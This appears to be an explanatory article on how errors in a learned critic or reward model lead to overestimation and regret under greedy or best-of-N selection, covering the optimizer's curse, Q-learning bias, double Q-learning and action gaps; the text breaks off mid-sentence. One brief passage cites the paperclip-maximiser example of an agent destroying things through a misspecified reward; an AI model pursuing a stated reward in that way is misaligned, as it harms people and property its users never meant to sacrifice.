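# How errors in a learned value function cause harm when actions are chosen by maximising it

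## What does it mean to choose actions by a learned value function?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how agents learn to act from rewards. The agent might be a robot arm, a program that plays video games or a language model that answers questions. Many such agents use a learned model to estimate how much future reward each action would bring, then take an action with a high estimate. The quantity being estimated is the value function, and researchers usually call the model the critic. No critic is exact, so the action with the highest estimate may be chosen partly because it is good and partly because the critic overestimates it. This has caused problems in Atari games, robot control and language models.

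### States, rewards and values

At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a number r (the reward) and moves to a new state. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards from now on. This sum usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

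The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π]

The value of an action fixes the first move and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, take a, then follow π]

The advantage is the difference between the two, or how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

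*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates these with a corridor of three cells and an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and only leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward, which is 1. If γ = 0.9 and the agent always moves down, the bottom cell is worth 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the top cell 0.81. In the middle cell, Q for moving down is 0.9. Moving up first delays the reward by two steps, so Q for moving up is 0.9³ = 0.729, and its advantage is −0.171. If γ = 1, both moves from the middle cell are worth 1, so the values no longer distinguish the shorter route from the longer one.

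V(s) is the same for every action in a state, so a choice between actions depends only on differences in Q. The action gap is the difference in Q between the best action and the next best, which is 0.171 in the middle cell. It can be tiny compared with the Q values.

### How a critic learns

Anyone who knows the rules of the corridor can calculate its values exactly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes dynamic programming, which computes values from known rules, from reinforcement learning, which estimates them from sampled transitions. Each transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The survey also separates prediction (estimating the return of a fixed policy) from control (finding the best policy). When control relies on the output of prediction, a critic's errors can affect which actions are chosen.

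One way to train a critic is regression on observed returns, known as Monte Carlo estimation. The agent runs to the end of an episode, adds up the discounted rewards into a return G, and nudges the estimate for each visited state towards it:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)]

Here η is a small learning rate. The target contains no estimates, but it varies a lot from run to run because it sums many random rewards. The learner also has to wait for the episode to finish before it can compute the target.

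The alternative is bootstrapping. The critic's own estimate for the next state, s′, stands in for the rest of the episode:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

This is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Q-learning, its best-known form for action values, uses the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. In the corridor, all estimates start at zero and only the last step gives a reward, so in the first episode only the estimate for moving down from the bottom cell changes, becoming 1. In the second episode the middle cell's estimate becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third the top cell's becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Errors spread backwards in the same way. If the bottom cell's estimate had wrongly been 1.3, the middle cell's would have become 1.17 and the top cell's about 1.05.

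Errors can also grow during training, because Q-learning maximises over its value estimates then as well as when it chooses actions. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) trained critics for a simulated humanoid that has to cross a giant maze. The reward at each step is either −1 or 0, so no true value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 runs with ordinary one-step TD, the average estimate rose above 900. One-step TD solved none of the five maze tasks.

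Using more observed rewards before bootstrapping helped only up to a point. Four steps of real reward brought success to 38.4%, but 64 steps brought it down to 6.1%. Abraham and colleagues attribute the decline to the logged rewards, which depend on what the earlier behaviour did next, so a good action followed by poor ones looks poor. Even an accurately recorded return can therefore measure the value of the wrong policy.

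### Three ways of choosing against a critic

Q̂(s,a) denotes the critic's estimate. If the actions form a short list, such as the buttons of a game controller, the agent can score them all and take the one with the highest score, called the greedy choice.

When actions are continuous motor commands or paragraphs of text, there are too many to evaluate each one. Best-of-N instead samples N candidates from a base policy, often one that imitates recorded behaviour, and takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the three things that determine the result: the distribution that proposes actions, the value function's ranking of them, and N. With N = 1, the value function has no effect on the choice. As N grows, the choice approaches the action with the highest estimate among all those the base policy is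 at all likely to propose.

The remaining way uses the critic's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the action would raise its estimate fastest. Developers can train a policy along this direction until its actions score highly. They can also leave the policy alone and steer it while it runs, as Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) do in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. Their base policy builds each action out of random noise in many small steps, and the critic's gradient bends those steps. The distribution they aim for is

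π(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) · exp(Q̂(s,a)/β)

A large β keeps the agent close to its base policy, and a small one gives the critic more weight.

Choosing actions with a critic often works well. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares two critic-based methods, best-of-N and a policy trained to raise the critic's estimates, with a method that uses no critic and imitates the robot's own successful attempts. Both critic-based methods improved more than imitation on tasks outside the training set, and the trained policy beat best-of-N by a clear margin. The critic's estimates therefore contain useful information, and a method that ignores them gives up some improvement.

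Best-of-N can return only actions the base policy proposes, whereas following the critic's gradient can move an action into regions where the critic has no training data. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling industrial processes, describes how a policy trained on a fixed dataset can drift towards actions whose high value estimates are only extrapolations.

### Reward models as one-step critics

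Language models use a second kind of critic, a reward model, which takes a prompt and a complete response and returns a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. A 2025 textbook with the same title explains how this simplifies the problem: the response does not determine the next prompt, one reward covers the entire response, and there is usually no discounting. In a one-step problem, Q(s,a) is the expected reward, so the reward model serves as the critic and there is no bootstrapping to spread errors.

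There is a complication about the scale. Reward models usually learn from comparisons in which a person sees two responses and picks one. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that response y₁ wins as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where x is the prompt and r the score. Only the difference between scores enters. Adding 100 to every score fits the data equally well, and Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify relative rewards only. Asking how far a reward model overrates a response therefore makes no sense until someone fixes a common zero. The ranking, and hence the choice, is unaffected.

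### Where the errors come from

Any estimate splits into the true value and an error:

Q̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) + ε(s,a)

The agent has access only to the estimated value of each action, which is the true value Q plus an error ε. An action can rank highest because Q is high or because ε is, so the estimate for the chosen action tends to be too high. This is called the optimizer's curse.

Some of the error is sampling noise from limited data. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes a test of best-of-N on two robot tasks, opening a drawer and sliding a plate, in which the candidates were noisy copies of one sensible action. The amount of training data clearly decided whether selection helped or hurt. A single copy, taken without selection, earned 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, picking the best of 16 earned only 530 and 375. With a scorer trained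 on 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single copy at every N. Lower noise may not be the only reason for the improvement, because more data also fills in gaps between examples.

Approximation adds error even when the data contain no noise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted polynomials to exact values at a few sampled states. An inflexible polynomial missed some of these points, while a more flexible one passed through them all but was further from the true values between them.

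An agent that learns from a fixed dataset never tries the actions missing from it, and as Zhou and colleagues note, experience never corrects the value estimates for those actions. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) sets up a small problem in which the true value of an action is minus the distance left to the goal. The training actions all lie inside a disc, while the candidates lie both inside and outside it. For critics trained to match actions with goals, adding candidates raised the score of the chosen action and lowered its true value. A TD critic trained on the same data kept its losses low. Missing data therefore made the failure possible, but whether it occurred depended on how the critic was trained.

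Average accuracy can hide errors of this sort. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures a reward model's quality by its mean squared error over responses drawn from the base policy. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 5, and a model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses exactly and the other one 10 points too high. Its root-mean-square error is only about 0.3, yet if we pick the highest-scoring response, an overrated response is chosen whenever the candidates include one.

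The last source is an objective that was wrong to begin with. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the well-known example of an agent rewarded for the number of paper clips it makes, whose user forgot to list the things it must not destroy on the way. Let Q stand for the value of what the user wants and Qₚ for value as the stated reward counts it. Then

Q̂ − Q = (Q̂ − Qₚ) + (Qₚ − Q)

More data of the same kind can shrink the first bracket but not the second, which is misspecification. Discussions of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, often fail to distinguish the two.

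### Overestimation and regret

Two quantities describe what an error does to a choice. Overestimation is the estimated value of the chosen action minus its true value. (*Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the word more widely, for any action whose estimate exceeds what the greedy policy would really earn after it.) Regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the chosen one. Here are three actions and three invented critics, each used greedily:

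| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Choice | Overestimation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 4 | 3 | | | |
| Critic 1 | 30 | 24 | 23 | A | 20 | 0 |
| Critic 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | B | 0 | 6 |
| Critic 3 | 10 | 4 | 15 | C | 12 | 7 |

Critic 1's estimates are far too high, but they lead to the best possible choice. Critic 2's estimate is exactly right for the action it selects, yet the agent loses more than half the available value. The second case is harder to notice in practice because the predicted and actual values are both 4, and nothing in that result shows that A would have yielded 10. Checking predictions against outcomes detects overestimation, but detecting regret requires some knowledge of the actions not taken.

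A short inequality ties regret to the errors. Call the chosen action â and the best one a°. Since â had the highest estimate, Q(â) + ε(â) is at least Q(a°) + ε(a°), and rearranging gives

regret = Q(a°) − Q(â) ≤ ε(â) − ε(a°)

Only the difference between the two errors matters. Critic 1 adds 20 to every value, so the difference is zero and so is the regret. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise observe that in Q-learning the policy would be no worse if all values were too high by the same amount.

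They add that errors in practice differ between states, and that bootstrapping then passes false comparisons between states back to earlier decisions. Critic 1 can cause harm this way. Suppose an earlier state offers one route to the state in the table and another to a state worth 15, which the critic values correctly. Critic 1 values the table's state at 30, but the best action there earns 10. Ignoring discounting, the agent takes the first route and earns 5 less than it could have, even though it chooses the best action once it arrives.

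## Why is the action that looks best usually overrated?

A critic's estimates can be right on average for every action and still be too high on average for the action the agent takes. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*, which is about business decisions. A firm that estimates the worth of several projects and funds the one with the highest estimate earns less than forecast, on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, compares the winning estimate to a student's best grade from several exams, which usually overstates the student's ability even though each grade may be a fair measure of it.

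The curse does not require a biased critic. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the noise in each one averages out to zero:

E[Q̂(a)] = Q(a) for every action a

As before, â is the action with the highest estimate and a° is the action that is truly best. Ben-Haim's proof takes one line:

Q̂(â) − Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − Q(a°) ≥ Q̂(a°) − Q(a°)

The left inequality holds because no action is truly worth more than a°, and the right one because no action has a higher estimate than â. When we average over the noise, the last term becomes zero, since the estimate for a° is unbiased and a° does not depend on the noise. The first term is the overestimation, so its average cannot be negative.

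The middle term gives a stronger result, which also follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function such as the maximum, the average of the function is at least the function of the average:

E[max Q̂(a)] ≥ max E[Q̂(a)] = max Q(a)

On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value of the best action available, not just that of the action chosen. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, point out that the average highest estimate equals the best action's true value only if the noise never stops that action from ranking first.

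For example, suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is either 9 or 11 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the average is 10 and the curse disappears. If they always err in opposite directions, the higher estimate is always 11. Smith and Winkler use a case like this to show that positively correlated errors weaken the curse. They expect such correlation to be common, because estimates for different options often depend on the same quantity, such as the amount of oil in a field.

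The proof also connects overestimation to regret. On average,

overestimation = (winning estimate − best true value) + regret

Neither part on the right can be negative on average, so with unbiased estimates the expected regret is at most the expected overestimation, and it can be much less.

### How large is the overestimation?

Suppose that n actions are all truly worth zero and that their estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is below some number v only if all n estimates are below v, which has probability F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability for a single estimate. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

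E[max] = ∫ v · n F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ f(v) dv

where f is the density of one estimate. The result is 0.56 for two actions, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The true values are all zero, so these numbers are also the expected overestimation. With noise of standard deviation σ, multiply them by σ.

The numbers rise because more estimates give more chances of an extreme error. A single estimate is more than two standard deviations too high about 2% of the time. The chance that at least one is that far too high is about 7% with three estimates and about 90% with a hundred. But the numbers rise slowly, by only about one standard deviation from ten actions to a hundred.

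Smith and Winkler call equal true values "in a sense, the worst possible case", which is right for the error in the forecast. But it is the least harmful case for the choice, because regret is zero whichever action the agent takes.

Overestimation shrinks once the true values differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with noise of standard deviation 1:

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected overestimation |
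|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

When Δ = 0, all three options are equally good, so the 33% is just the chance of picking a particular one. When Δ = 1, the winning estimate exceeds the best true value by about 0.22, and adding regret of about 0.32 gives the total overestimation of 0.54. From the first row to the third, overestimation falls by a third while regret rises from zero.

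The overestimation figures come from *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 at Δ = 1, and 0.05 instead of 0.21 at Δ = 2. Comparing the winning estimate with the best true value, which leaves out the regret, would give numbers close to those lower ones. The curse looks considerably more persistent in the corrected table, where it fades only once the options are two or three standard deviations apart.

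All of this arithmetic assumes independent normal noise, which a neural network is unlikely to have. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a bound that needs neither assumption. Take m actions of equal true value V, with errors that add up to zero and have a mean square of C. Then the highest estimate is at least

V + √(C/(m − 1))

With five actions and C = 4, for instance, at least one action must be overrated by 1 or more. The minimum occurs when four actions are overrated by 1 and the fifth is underrated by 4. The bound falls as m grows, but van Hasselt and colleagues stress that this is because the minimum is a contrived case. In their simulations with normally distributed noise, the overestimation rose with the number of actions.

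A closely related effect in economics is the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, each relying on its own estimate of the field's value, the highest bid tends to come from the company that overestimated the most, so the winner often pays too much. The optimizer's curse involves one decision-maker estimating the values of many options, rather than many bidders estimating the value of one object. Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that the mathematical structure is similar.

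### How Q-learning passes the error backwards

Errors of this kind do not cancel out over many decisions. Gelman explains why, using a decision tree in which chance leads to one of many situations and each offers two options. If we pick the option with the higher estimate in every situation and then average those estimates, we overestimate the value of the whole tree. When the two options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal noise, the higher estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. Averaging over a thousand situations makes the error more predictable but no smaller. Gelman adds that the error here is in the forecast, not in the optimizer's decisions.

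In Q-learning the forecast matters more, because it becomes training data: each target contains a maximum over noisy estimates, and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this can go. They assumed independent errors spread evenly between −u and u. If all n actions in the next state are equally good, the maximum is too high by an average of

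c = u(n − 1)/(n + 1)

and discounting reduces the effect on the target to γc. This is the largest possible value. If the best action is so far ahead that its error range does not overlap with any other, the maximum has no bias. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the problem to be worse in navigation, where many movements lead to similar places, than in board games, where few moves are good.

Now consider a path to a goal where the last move earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns anything. If the bias is c at every step, each estimate is γ times the sum of the next estimate and c. With five actions and u = 0.1, c is about 0.067:

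| Moves before the last one | True value, γ = 0.9 | Estimate, γ = 0.9 | True value, γ = 0.95 | Estimate, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.950 | 1.013 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.924 | 0.903 | 1.026 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 1.038 |

When γ = 0.9, the estimates are too high but still increase towards the goal, so an agent that follows them gets there. When γ = 0.95, they increase away from the goal, so an agent that follows them moves away from it. The direction reverses at γ = 1/(1 + c), or about 0.94 in this example. Less discounting causes this reversal because it brings the true values of neighbouring states closer together while the bias stays about the same.

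A constant bias of the maximum size is a worst case, but Thrun and Schwartz also considered a path on which every value is correct except the first. On a path of 60 moves with five actions, no discount factor works unless u is below about 0.0094, less than 1% of the final reward. They then trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle to a goal. With their best-performing approximator, learning failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With a weaker approximator, the learned values were often 10 or more above their targets, even though the largest possible reward was 1.

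Inflated estimates for later steps can also lead the agent to choose a clearly worse action, as with the two routes in the earlier example. Fox and colleagues note that an agent that explores by following its estimates will naturally correct this error, because it will visit the overrated region, collect data there and bring the estimates down. This remedy isn't available to agents limited to a fixed dataset.

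Even with plenty of data, the error may shrink only slowly. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt trained Q-learning to play roulette, with 170 possible bets of $1 and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and walking away is worth exactly $0, so the agent should leave at once. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of learning rates reduced this to about $9.60. The bets were overrated almost equally, so the error hardly affected the choice among them. But walking away ends the game, so its value involves no maximum over later estimates. That value stayed at $0, which made walking away look like the worst action.

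### Choosing with one critic and valuing with another

Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick the next action and to say what that action is worth, so the error that won the action its place also goes into the target. Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, Q̂ᴬ and Q̂ᴮ, and uses each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. When it is A's turn, the target is

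r + γ Q̂ᴮ(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q̂ᴬ(s′,a)

The action that value function A rates highest, a*, may rank first because A happens to overestimate it. Value function B learned from different experiences, so there is no reason to expect the same error in B. If B is unbiased and independent of A, its estimate for a* is right on average.

Double Q-learning can underestimate the value of the best action in the next state, because the action it evaluates may not be the best one. The shortfall is exactly the expected regret of choosing by A. In the three-option example with Δ = 1, the best option is worth 1. The average estimate of the maximum would be 1.22 with a single set of estimates and 0.68 with two independent sets with the same noise, which is slightly further from the truth. If all actions are equally good, there is no regret and therefore no bias, which is why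 double Q-learning works so well in roulette, where almost all the bets are equivalent.

Van Hasselt and colleagues later adapted the idea to DQN, a deep Q-learning agent for Atari games. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network for computing targets, so their version, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and estimates its value with the older copy. The change helped even though the two networks are not independent. DQN's estimates had ended up well above the returns its policy earned, and in two games with extreme overestimation its scores dropped as the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the real returns, and it scored much higher on several games. The two agents differ only in how they compute the target, so this is good evidence that overestimation was making the policy worse.

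In *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, Özalp (2026) still treats overestimation as a systematic problem in agents that train a policy alongside a critic. Özalp derives a limit on the bias for a softened maximum, which also gives some weight to lower-valued actions. The limit is proportional to the critic's variance and gets looser as the softened maximum approaches a hard one.

A more accurate value for the chosen action does not make it a better action. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-VI*, demonstrate this with a small simulation they ran while developing an algorithm for training critics. An action is a number a between −1 and 1, and its true value is

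Q(a) = 1 − a²

so the best action is 0. Two critics for choosing actions both overrate those near 0.55, one by up to 0.45 and the other by up to 0.225. A third critic, for valuing the choice, has a smaller error of 0.12 near −0.55. Every estimate also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. At each step the simulation draws 64 candidate actions at random, picks one and adds the error in its estimated value to a running total:

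Bₜ = 0.98 Bₜ₋₁ + (Q̂(aₜ) − Q(aₜ))

With a discount factor of 0.98, a steady error of 0.45 per step would add up to about 20 over the 120 steps of each run. Zou and colleagues averaged 300 runs for each of three methods.

The first method picked the action with the highest estimate from the first critic and used that same estimate as the action's value. It accumulated a large positive bias. For example, the action 0.55 has a true value of about 0.70, but the first critic's estimate is about 1.15, which is above the true maximum of 1.

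The second method chose actions the same way but took their values from the third critic. The accumulated bias stayed near zero, but the chosen actions were about as far from 0 as before. The agent now accurately estimated the value of a poor action, and its regret was unchanged.

The third method ranked actions differently, scoring each by the average of the first two critics' estimates minus the difference between them. It then estimated the chosen action's value with the third critic, capping the estimate at that average. Ignoring noise, the action 0.55 has an average estimate of about 1.04 and a difference of 0.225. Its score is therefore 0.81, which is below the score of 1 for the action 0, so the method chooses 0. This method chose much better actions and limited the bias.

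The third method depends on the critics disagreeing where they are wrong, and Zou and colleagues built that disagreement into the simulation. If both critics had overrated the bad action, 0.55, by the full 0.45, the difference between them would have been zero, the action's score would have been 1.15, and it would have been chosen again. Zou and colleagues note that disagreement cannot reveal an error that both critics share.

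### Correcting the estimate with a prior

Smith and Winkler propose to correct the estimates before choosing. Their method is Bayesian: it starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the true values are likely to be before anyone has estimated them, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the estimates. Suppose true values are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. The corrected estimate is

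μ + k(Q̂ − μ), with k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

This shrinks every estimate towards the prior mean. If the noise is small compared with the real differences between actions, k is close to 1 and the estimates barely change. If the true values are all the same, τ is zero, so every estimate shrinks to μ and the overestimation disappears.

Suppose there are ten actions, with μ = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, and the highest one averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Since k is one half, the corrected estimate averages 1.09. The chosen action's true value has the same average, so the uncorrected estimate is too high by about 1.09 on average.

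Choosing the action with the highest corrected estimate does not bring the curse back. Each corrected estimate equals the expected true value of its action, given everything the agent has observed. The agent's choice depends only on those same observations, so learning which action won adds no information, and the winner's corrected estimate is still right on average. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) objected that the correction only produces new estimates, so picking the highest of them should bring the curse back. It would if the new estimates were unbiased in the old sense, meaning that they average out to the true value when that value is held fixed.

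The correction may not change the decision, though. If all actions have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, shrinking the estimates preserves their order. The agent takes the same action with the same regret, and only its estimate of that action's value improves. The order can change when the actions have different priors or when the critic's estimates are noisier for some actions than for others.

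Finding the prior is the hard part. Ben-Haim asks of the probability distributions the method requires, "Where do you get these pdf's?" If the prior is wrong, the correction will be the wrong size. Suppose the true values in the ten-action example had a standard deviation of 0.5, but the agent still assumed 1. The winner's corrected estimate would average about 0.86, while its true value would average only about 0.34. The corrected estimate is much closer to the true value than the uncorrected estimate of 1.72, but it is still too high.

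One solution is to learn the prior from many similar decisions. The variance of the estimates across actions is roughly τ² + σ², so if the noise variance is known, subtracting it gives the variance of the true values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) develops a more flexible version for collections of experiments, in which a shared scale sets the typical amount of shrinkage and each experiment can depart from it. This is harder with a critic, because its errors are rarely independent and their size is usually unknown. A prior learned from the critic's own estimates also includes any error they share. If every estimate is 20 too high, the learned mean will be 20 too high, and shrinking towards it will not remove the error.

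## When do near-equal values make the choice fragile, and what does that cost?

When two actions have almost the same true value, a small error in the critic can reverse their ranking, but the agent loses little by taking the worse one. A mistake loses more value when the gap between the actions is large, but only a large error can cause it. The expected loss depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much value it loses, and for two actions it can be found with a short calculation.

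### Two actions with a gap between them

Suppose the better of two actions is worth D more than the other, so D is the action gap. The critic's estimate of each action has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The agent takes the worse action whenever the noise favours it by more than D. The difference between the two errors is also normally distributed, with standard deviation s√2, so

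P(wrong choice) = Φ(−D/(s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A wrong choice costs D and a right one costs nothing, which gives

expected regret = D · Φ(−D/(s√2))

The expected overestimation also has a simple formula, s√2 · φ(D/(s√2)), where φ is the standard normal density. With s = 0.1, the results are:

| Gap D | Chance of a wrong choice | Expected regret | Expected overestimation |
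|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47% | 0.005 | 0.056 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.018 | 0.053 |
| 0.1 | 24% | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 8% | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

As the gap D grows, regret rises to a maximum of about 0.24s when D is about 1.06s, then falls. Overestimation falls throughout, as it did in the earlier example with three options. In the first row, the agent overrates its choice by more than half a standard deviation of the noise but loses almost nothing.

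Fox and colleagues make the same argument without the formula. The agent rarely picks the wrong action if the gap is large compared with the noise, and picking the wrong one hardly matters if the gap is very small. They conclude that the greedy policy loses value only when the gap is about the size of the noise. The exception is bias passed back from later states, as in the earlier example of two routes.

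The peak at 1.06s appears when the gap varies and the noise stays fixed. If the gap stays fixed and the noise increases, regret always rises towards D/2, the average loss from choosing by coin toss. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) mentions an average gap of 0.04 in one case of deep Q-learning, and notes that minor changes to the estimates can then quickly change the greedy action. If the true gap were also 0.04, a coin toss between the top two actions would lose 0.02 on average. But the 0.04 is a gap between estimates, and the true gap can be larger, so a small measured gap does not guarantee that mistakes do little harm.

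Errors that both actions share cancel out. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 0.141 to 0.045. With D = 0.1, the chance of a wrong choice falls from 24% to about 1.3%. Extra actions make a wrong choice more likely. If nine equally good actions all trail the best one by 0.1, with independent noise, the agent misses the best action about 66% of the time, and its expected regret is 0.066, compared with 0.024 for two actions. It still cannot lose more than 0.1. These figures assume that the critic is equally noisy about every action, which is often untrue.

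### Gaps across many states

An agent makes decisions in many states, each with its own gap. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) offers an explanation for why agents often perform almost perfectly while their value estimates are still far from correct. The explanation depends on how many states have small gaps.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions and neither value estimate is wrong by more than ε. The agent can choose the worse action only if the gap between their true values is at most 2ε, because at worst the better action's estimate is ε too low and the other's is ε too high. A wrong choice therefore loses at most 2ε, and the average loss per choice is at most 2ε multiplied by the fraction of states whose gap is above zero and no more than 2ε. States with a gap of zero are excluded because neither action is a mistake there.

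Farahmand assumes that the fraction of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants that describe the task. The average loss per choice is then at most

c(2ε)^(1+ζ)

If ζ = 0, small gaps may be common and the limit shrinks only in proportion to the error. If ζ = 1, as when gaps are spread evenly near zero, halving the error cuts the limit to a quarter. With a larger ζ, small gaps are rarer and the limit shrinks even faster. Farahmand extends the limit from one choice to the whole future by multiplying it by a factor that allows for mistakes leading the agent into states the best policy rarely visits.

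Farahmand computed values in repeated rounds for a chain of 500 states with known rules and a discount factor of 0.95. After k rounds, the largest error in the estimates had shrunk in proportion to 0.95^k, but the average loss from acting on them had shrunk faster, roughly in proportion to 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds would cut the error to about 1/13 of its starting size and the loss to about 1/115.

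Normally distributed noise gives a similar result. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and s = 0.1, the agent chooses the wrong action in about 5.6% of states and its average regret is 0.005. Halving the noise halves the number of wrong choices and cuts the average regret to a quarter, because the remaining mistakes also lose less value on average.

Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) applied this idea in *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*. Their algorithm trains a classifier to reproduce the greedy choice, and weights each mistake by the estimated gap in that state. Suppose a simple classifier has to get one of two states wrong, and the gaps are 5 and 0.01. With equal weights, it may well get the state with the gap of 5 wrong. Farahmand and colleagues warn that equal weights can lead to surprisingly bad policies.

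### When actions are continuous

A motor command can take any value in a range. If true value changes smoothly with the action, some other actions are always almost as good as the best one, so there is no gap between the best action and the next best. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) replaces the gap with a measure of how quickly true value falls as the action moves away from the best one in either direction.

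A simple example has a true value of

Q(a) = 1 − ka²

where k sets how sharply the peak curves. The best action is 0. Now suppose the critic's error is a gentle slope, g:

Q̂(a) = 1 − ka² + ga

The estimate is highest where its derivative, −2ka + g, is zero. The agent therefore chooses

â = g/(2k), with regret kâ² = g²/(4k)

For the same slope error, a peak ten times flatter moves the choice ten times as far and costs ten times as much.

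With a fixed slope error, a flatter peak increases regret because the choice moves further along the slope, to an action where the estimate is more wrong. At the chosen action, the estimate is too high by g·â, or g²/(2k), which is always twice the regret. This is consistent with the result for two actions, where confusing near-equal values caused little regret, and with the inequality from the first section, which implies that regret cannot exceed twice the largest value error, however flat the peak is. A fixed slope error does not fix the value error, but a limit on the value error also limits how far the slope error can continue.

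Restricting actions to the range from −1 to 1 provides such a limit. With g = 0.1, the value error is never more than 0.1, so regret cannot exceed 0.2:

| Curvature k | Chosen action | Value error there | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Regret is highest at k = 0.05, where the chosen action just reaches the end of the range. Flattening the peak further cannot move the choice any farther, so the same mistake causes less regret. When the true values are completely flat, the agent takes the most extreme action available and loses nothing. As with two actions, regret is highest at intermediate values, where the peak is flat enough for the error to move the choice a long way but curved enough for that move to lose a meaningful amount of value.

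Wang and colleagues derive how quickly regret shrinks as data grows. Suppose the value error and its slope both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. If true value falls with the square of the distance from the peak, as in the example, regret can shrink in proportion to 1/n, which matches its dependence on g² in the formula above. A hundred times more data then reduces the value error by a factor of 10 and the regret by a factor of 100. If value falls with the fourth power of the distance, which makes the top much flatter, the same data reduces regret by a factor of only about 22. If the errors can differ sharply between neighbouring actions, regret is only guaranteed to shrink as fast as the value error. The faster rates also require that the agent rarely meets states with unusually flat peaks.

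### Curvature and jerky control

Curvature also affects how steadily an agent acts from one moment to the next. As the state changes, the slope of the critic's estimate changes, and its highest point moves. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, calculate how far it moves. With one action variable a and one state variable, again written s, the greedy action a* changes at the rate

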